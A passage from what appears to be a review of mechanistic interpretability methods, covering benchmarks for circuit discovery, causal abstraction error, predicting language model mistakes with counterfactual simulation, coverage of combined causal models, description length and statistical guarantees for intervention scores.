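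Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the unassigned components during training and penalised any change in the output. In the 16 models they examined most closely, components outside the circuit then had little effect. The same was true when they replaced activations with averages, but not when they set activations to zero (zero ablation). They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. So even a built-in answer is known to be correct only for certain kinds of intervention.

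One study compared five automated circuit searches on models whose circuits were already known. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown either method to be better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages several gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. This ranking may not carry over to ordinary models, because the gradients in the models tested were unusually small.

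The searches were also easier than choosing a decomposition. Training had tied each variable to particular attention heads or MLPs, so a search only had to pick the right connections between given parts. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning variables to subspaces in future models, which would test methods such as distributed alignment search.

### Explanations with deliberate flaws

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested scores used to evaluate explanations. They assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor and one Tracr transformer. They wrote the alignment maps by hand, introduced flaws, and checked whether more than thirty scores could distinguish the valid explanations from the flawed ones. Scores based on outputs,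 input sensitivity or probes could not reliably distinguish them. Scores based on causal abstraction performed best.

Their own score, the causal abstraction error, is the average distance between the two sides of the equation that defines causal abstraction:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),\; \tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\big)\Big]$$

*D* measures how far apart two sets of values are. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs and uses only values that some source input produces. The new score can compare intermediate variables too, and it sets variables to any value in their range. It also randomly disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant.

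Six small systems isolate particular flaws. The table gives the flaws that each score detected, according to Méloux and colleagues:

| Flaw in the explanation | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without disturbing omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that scales the output | No | No | Yes |
| Omits a hidden backup path | No | No | Yes |
| Has the wrong intermediate value, corrected in the last step | No | Yes | Yes |
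| Adds a false link from an intermediate variable to the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is wrong only at values that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omits a real link from an intermediate variable to the output | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of the interchange intervention accuracy results are puzzling. In the last system, *m* = 2*x* + 1 and *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5, while the flawed explanation computes *y* = 3*x* + 2 directly from the input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 2, replacing the base's *m* with the source's makes the system output 8, but the explanation gives 5, so an ordinary interchange intervention should detect the flaw. It should also miss an error that appears only at intermediate values no input produces, because no source input can supply them. Méloux and colleagues' version of the score probably works differently, so these two rows are weak evidence about the usual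 version.

An explanation can match a system whenever intermediate values are swapped in from other inputs, yet fail when those values are set directly. Suppose the system computes *m* = 2*x* and then *m* + 3, while the explanation computes *m* = 3*x* and then 2*m*/3 + 3. Swapping in *m* from a source input of 4 gives 11 in both, and the outputs also match for every other source input. But setting *m* to 6 in both gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. The explanation is wrong only because the alignment map treats the two versions of *m* as the same number. If the map multiplied the system's *m* by 1.5, the explanation would be exactly right.

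Omitting a backup path may not always be a flaw. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, unit 3 carries a number to the output and unit 2 is dormant. Disturbing unit 2 changes the output, so the full score would penalise an explanation that names only unit 3, even though that explanation is correct for every ordinary input. The penalty makes sense only if the explanation should also cover unusual inputs.

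About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the flawed explanations, but rare errors require more. Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation of a transformer that ranks the tokens in a list. The explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in one in ten lists of ten tokens. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to list length. By the same reasoning, a 95% chance of catching an error that affects one input in a million requires about three million random interventions.

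The benchmark supports the test of omitted parts less than the perfect scores in the final column suggest. In eight of the ten systems, the explanation leaves nothing out, so the test had nothing to disturb. The score also takes the alignment map as given. Méloux and colleagues require each low-level variable to belong to at most one high-level variable, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

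### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard argued that variables native to a network should help predict what it does on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Using only familiar inputs, they located variables in the residual stream with distributed alignment search. They then changed the inputs in ways that should not matter and predicted which of the changed inputs the model would answer correctly.

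They used five tasks. Besides indirect object identification, the model had to say whether a price lies between two others (PriceTag), recall facts about named entities (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and follow instructions (UnlearnHP). Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new input and record the activations in the variable's subspace.
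2. Put these activations into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how often the outputs change as the high-level model predicts.

In indirect object identification, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name. If the answer in the new sentence is the second name, transferring that sentence's activations to a familiar sentence should make the model give the familiar sentence's second name. If such transfers usually fail, the method predicts that the model will get the new sentence wrong.

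Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence in its answers and with probes that they had trained to recognise correct answers on familiar inputs. They scored each method by how often it ranks a correctly answered input above a wrongly answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are five of the ten changes they tested, with the best of several confidence measures for each:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last word of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
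|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, lira instead of dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer inputs | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation came first on eight of the ten changes, but it had no such lead on familiar inputs. On familiar PriceTag inputs, for example, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. The probe had apparently learned signs that no longer indicated a correct answer when the currency changed.

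Counterfactual simulation also runs the model many extra times, so its lead could come from the procedure rather than the variables. Comparing probes trained at different locations is fairer. With names from another language, a probe scored 0.541 on activations outside the variable's subspace, 0.607 at the last word and 0.806 on the variable. With lira as the currency, the scores were 0.556, 0.627 and 0.693. But when Huang and colleagues rephrased the indirect object sentences, the probe outside the subspace did better than the one on the variable (0.749 against 0.665). Probing at the variable's location seems to help, but not always.

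Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting whether the model's answer was correct, but this relationship disappeared as the accuracy approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had strong causal effects but were still poor predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A variable the model uses can therefore be of little help in predicting its errors. They propose choosing between subspaces with similar intervention accuracy by comparing how well they predict correctness.

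This is some of the best evidence that causally located variables are useful beyond the inputs used to find them. It doesn't show which algorithm a model runs, because Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier work and did not compare them with alternatives. Two algorithms that always give the same answer, like those for the three pairs of objects, might both predict the model's mistakes.

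### How many inputs an explanation covers

An interchange intervention accuracy of 70% could mean that an explanation is right about most inputs or misleading about all. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, try to distinguish these possibilities by allowing different explanations for different inputs.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10. Some of their high-level models keep one number separate, others add two numbers before the third, and a trivial one adds all three in a single step. In the first four layers, the models that keep one number separate fitted well, but by layer 11 only the trivial model did. In the layers between, the model that adds *X* + *Y* first fitted better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from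 left to right and has no access to *Z* when it processes *Y*. But none of the non-trivial models fitted these layers completely.

The trivial model was perfectly accurate at every layer because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. Accuracy alone would therefore always favour it. Pîslar and colleagues add a measure of strength, which is the share of inputs that an explanation assigns to a non-trivial model. For each level of accuracy, they look for the combination of models that covers the most inputs:

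1. For every pair of inputs, record whether each high-level model predicts the results of swapping its variable between them.
2. For each model, gather as large a group of inputs as possible while keeping the average accuracy within the group above the chosen level.
3. Keep the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Assign any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

They also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)". At layer 10, some single models covered no more than half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while two combinations of them covered 75% and 88%. When the required accuracy fell to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them did not increase coverage.

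Coverage is higher partly because the method is free to choose the groups. It chooses them using the same interventions that it then scores, and it builds each group from swaps within that group. Splitting 48 inputs into two groups of 24 leaves out more than half of the possible swaps among them. The method also lists inputs without giving a rule for why the network would treat them differently. A rule such as "add *X* and *Y* first when *X* is small" would be more convincing, because one could test it on inputs that weren't used to choose the groups. Reporting coverage is still better than reporting accuracy alone, since it reveals explanations that are accurate only because they leave out the intermediate steps.

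### Description length

The trivial model is too coarse and the full list of weights is too fine. A standard that penalises both is the number of bits it takes to describe a model with the help of an explanation:

$$L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{model} \mid \text{explanation})$$

*L*(explanation) is the length of the explanation, and *L*(model | explanation) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the model from it. As an explanation, the full list of weights is very long but needs no corrections, while "It adds numbers" is short but leaves almost everything to the corrections. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it. They can separate the two terms this way because researchers know a network's weights exactly.

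They also require compositional faithfulness, which applies the limit to each part of a decomposition and not only to the whole. If *f* is what a part computes, and *f̂* is what one could reconstruct from the explanation of that part, then every part must satisfy

$$d(f, \hat{f}) \le \varepsilon$$

where *d* measures the difference between two functions and ε is the tolerance. This rules out calling each part of the matching circuit M "a logic gate", which is true but not enough to rebuild any of them. If one can reconstruct every part exactly, one also recovers the whole model's behaviour. With a tolerance above zero, small errors may grow as they pass from part to part, as they did in Anthropic's replacement model.

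Gauderis and colleagues illustrate description length with a classifier that takes 64 features and gives four scores, two for animals and two for colours. It is linear, so each part is just a matrix. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or connection in the diagram, and compare three decompositions:

| Decomposition | Diagram | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
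| Animal and colour parts that share a bottleneck | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| Separate animal and colour paths | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

With a shared bottleneck, a matrix reduces 32 of the features to four numbers. The animal part takes these four numbers as input, and the colour part takes them along with the other 32 features. With separate paths, the colour part takes only the other 32 features, which removes eight weights and one connection. The shortest of the three descriptions is also the easiest to understand.

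A shorter description is possible, however. Two matrices in sequence can always be multiplied into one, so a single matrix with 64 weights can replace the bottleneck and the animal part, which have 136 weights between them. Counting bits the same way, the total falls to 1,136 with exactly the same outputs. But the new description leaves out the four bottleneck numbers, which the network computes. It may suit someone who only wants to know which features affect the animal scores, but it cannot be used to predict what happens if the bottleneck is damaged.

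A shorter description can also be false. Suppose two of the bottleneck numbers are always equal, and the colour part adds one and subtracts the other. They cancel on every input, so the description with separate paths gives the right outputs and is 80 bits shorter. But changing only one of the two numbers would alter the colour scores, which couldn't happen if the paths were separate. Gauderis and colleagues' strict rule for simplifying a decomposition would forbid this simplification, because each original part must keep its function. The looser rule they expect people to use in practice would allow it, because that rule compares only the whole model's outputs.

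The shortest description therefore need not be the one the model uses, as with the datapoint unit in Olah's transcoder. It is also not always the easiest to understand. Gauderis and colleagues say that a shorter decomposition improves an explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as the extra bits needed to interpret its parts. They can guarantee this by using a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts that are easier to interpret, but whoever designs the code must already know which parts those are.

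### Guarantees for intervention scores

Researchers usually estimate an intervention score from a few thousand tests and report a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical guarantees. If each test gives a result between 0 and 1, and researchers fix the number of tests *n* in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

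of the measured one. For 1,000 tests, this is about 0.043. The guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often researchers look. The method also lets them concentrate on suspected failures, then reweights the results so that the average still refers to the original range of interventions. Intervals that narrow when the results vary little reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

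The guarantee applies only to the inputs and interventions that the researchers specify. To simplify a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept the 256 of 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement for the same simplified network fell to 68.9%.

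A guarantee also can't show that the variables are the right ones. Asiaee tested five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, each with between 3 and 13 attention heads. The test replaced a circuit's activations from a corrupted prompt with those from an intact one, and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name returned. All five circuits restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of it, and Asiaee could certify at least 95% for each. These certificates therefore give little evidence about whether the model's circuit has 3 heads or 13.

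According to Asiaee, the method addresses how to estimate a causal quantity, not whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure. More tests would measure the effect of Makelov and colleagues' direction in the layer 8 MLP more precisely, but they would not settle whether GPT-2 small uses that direction.
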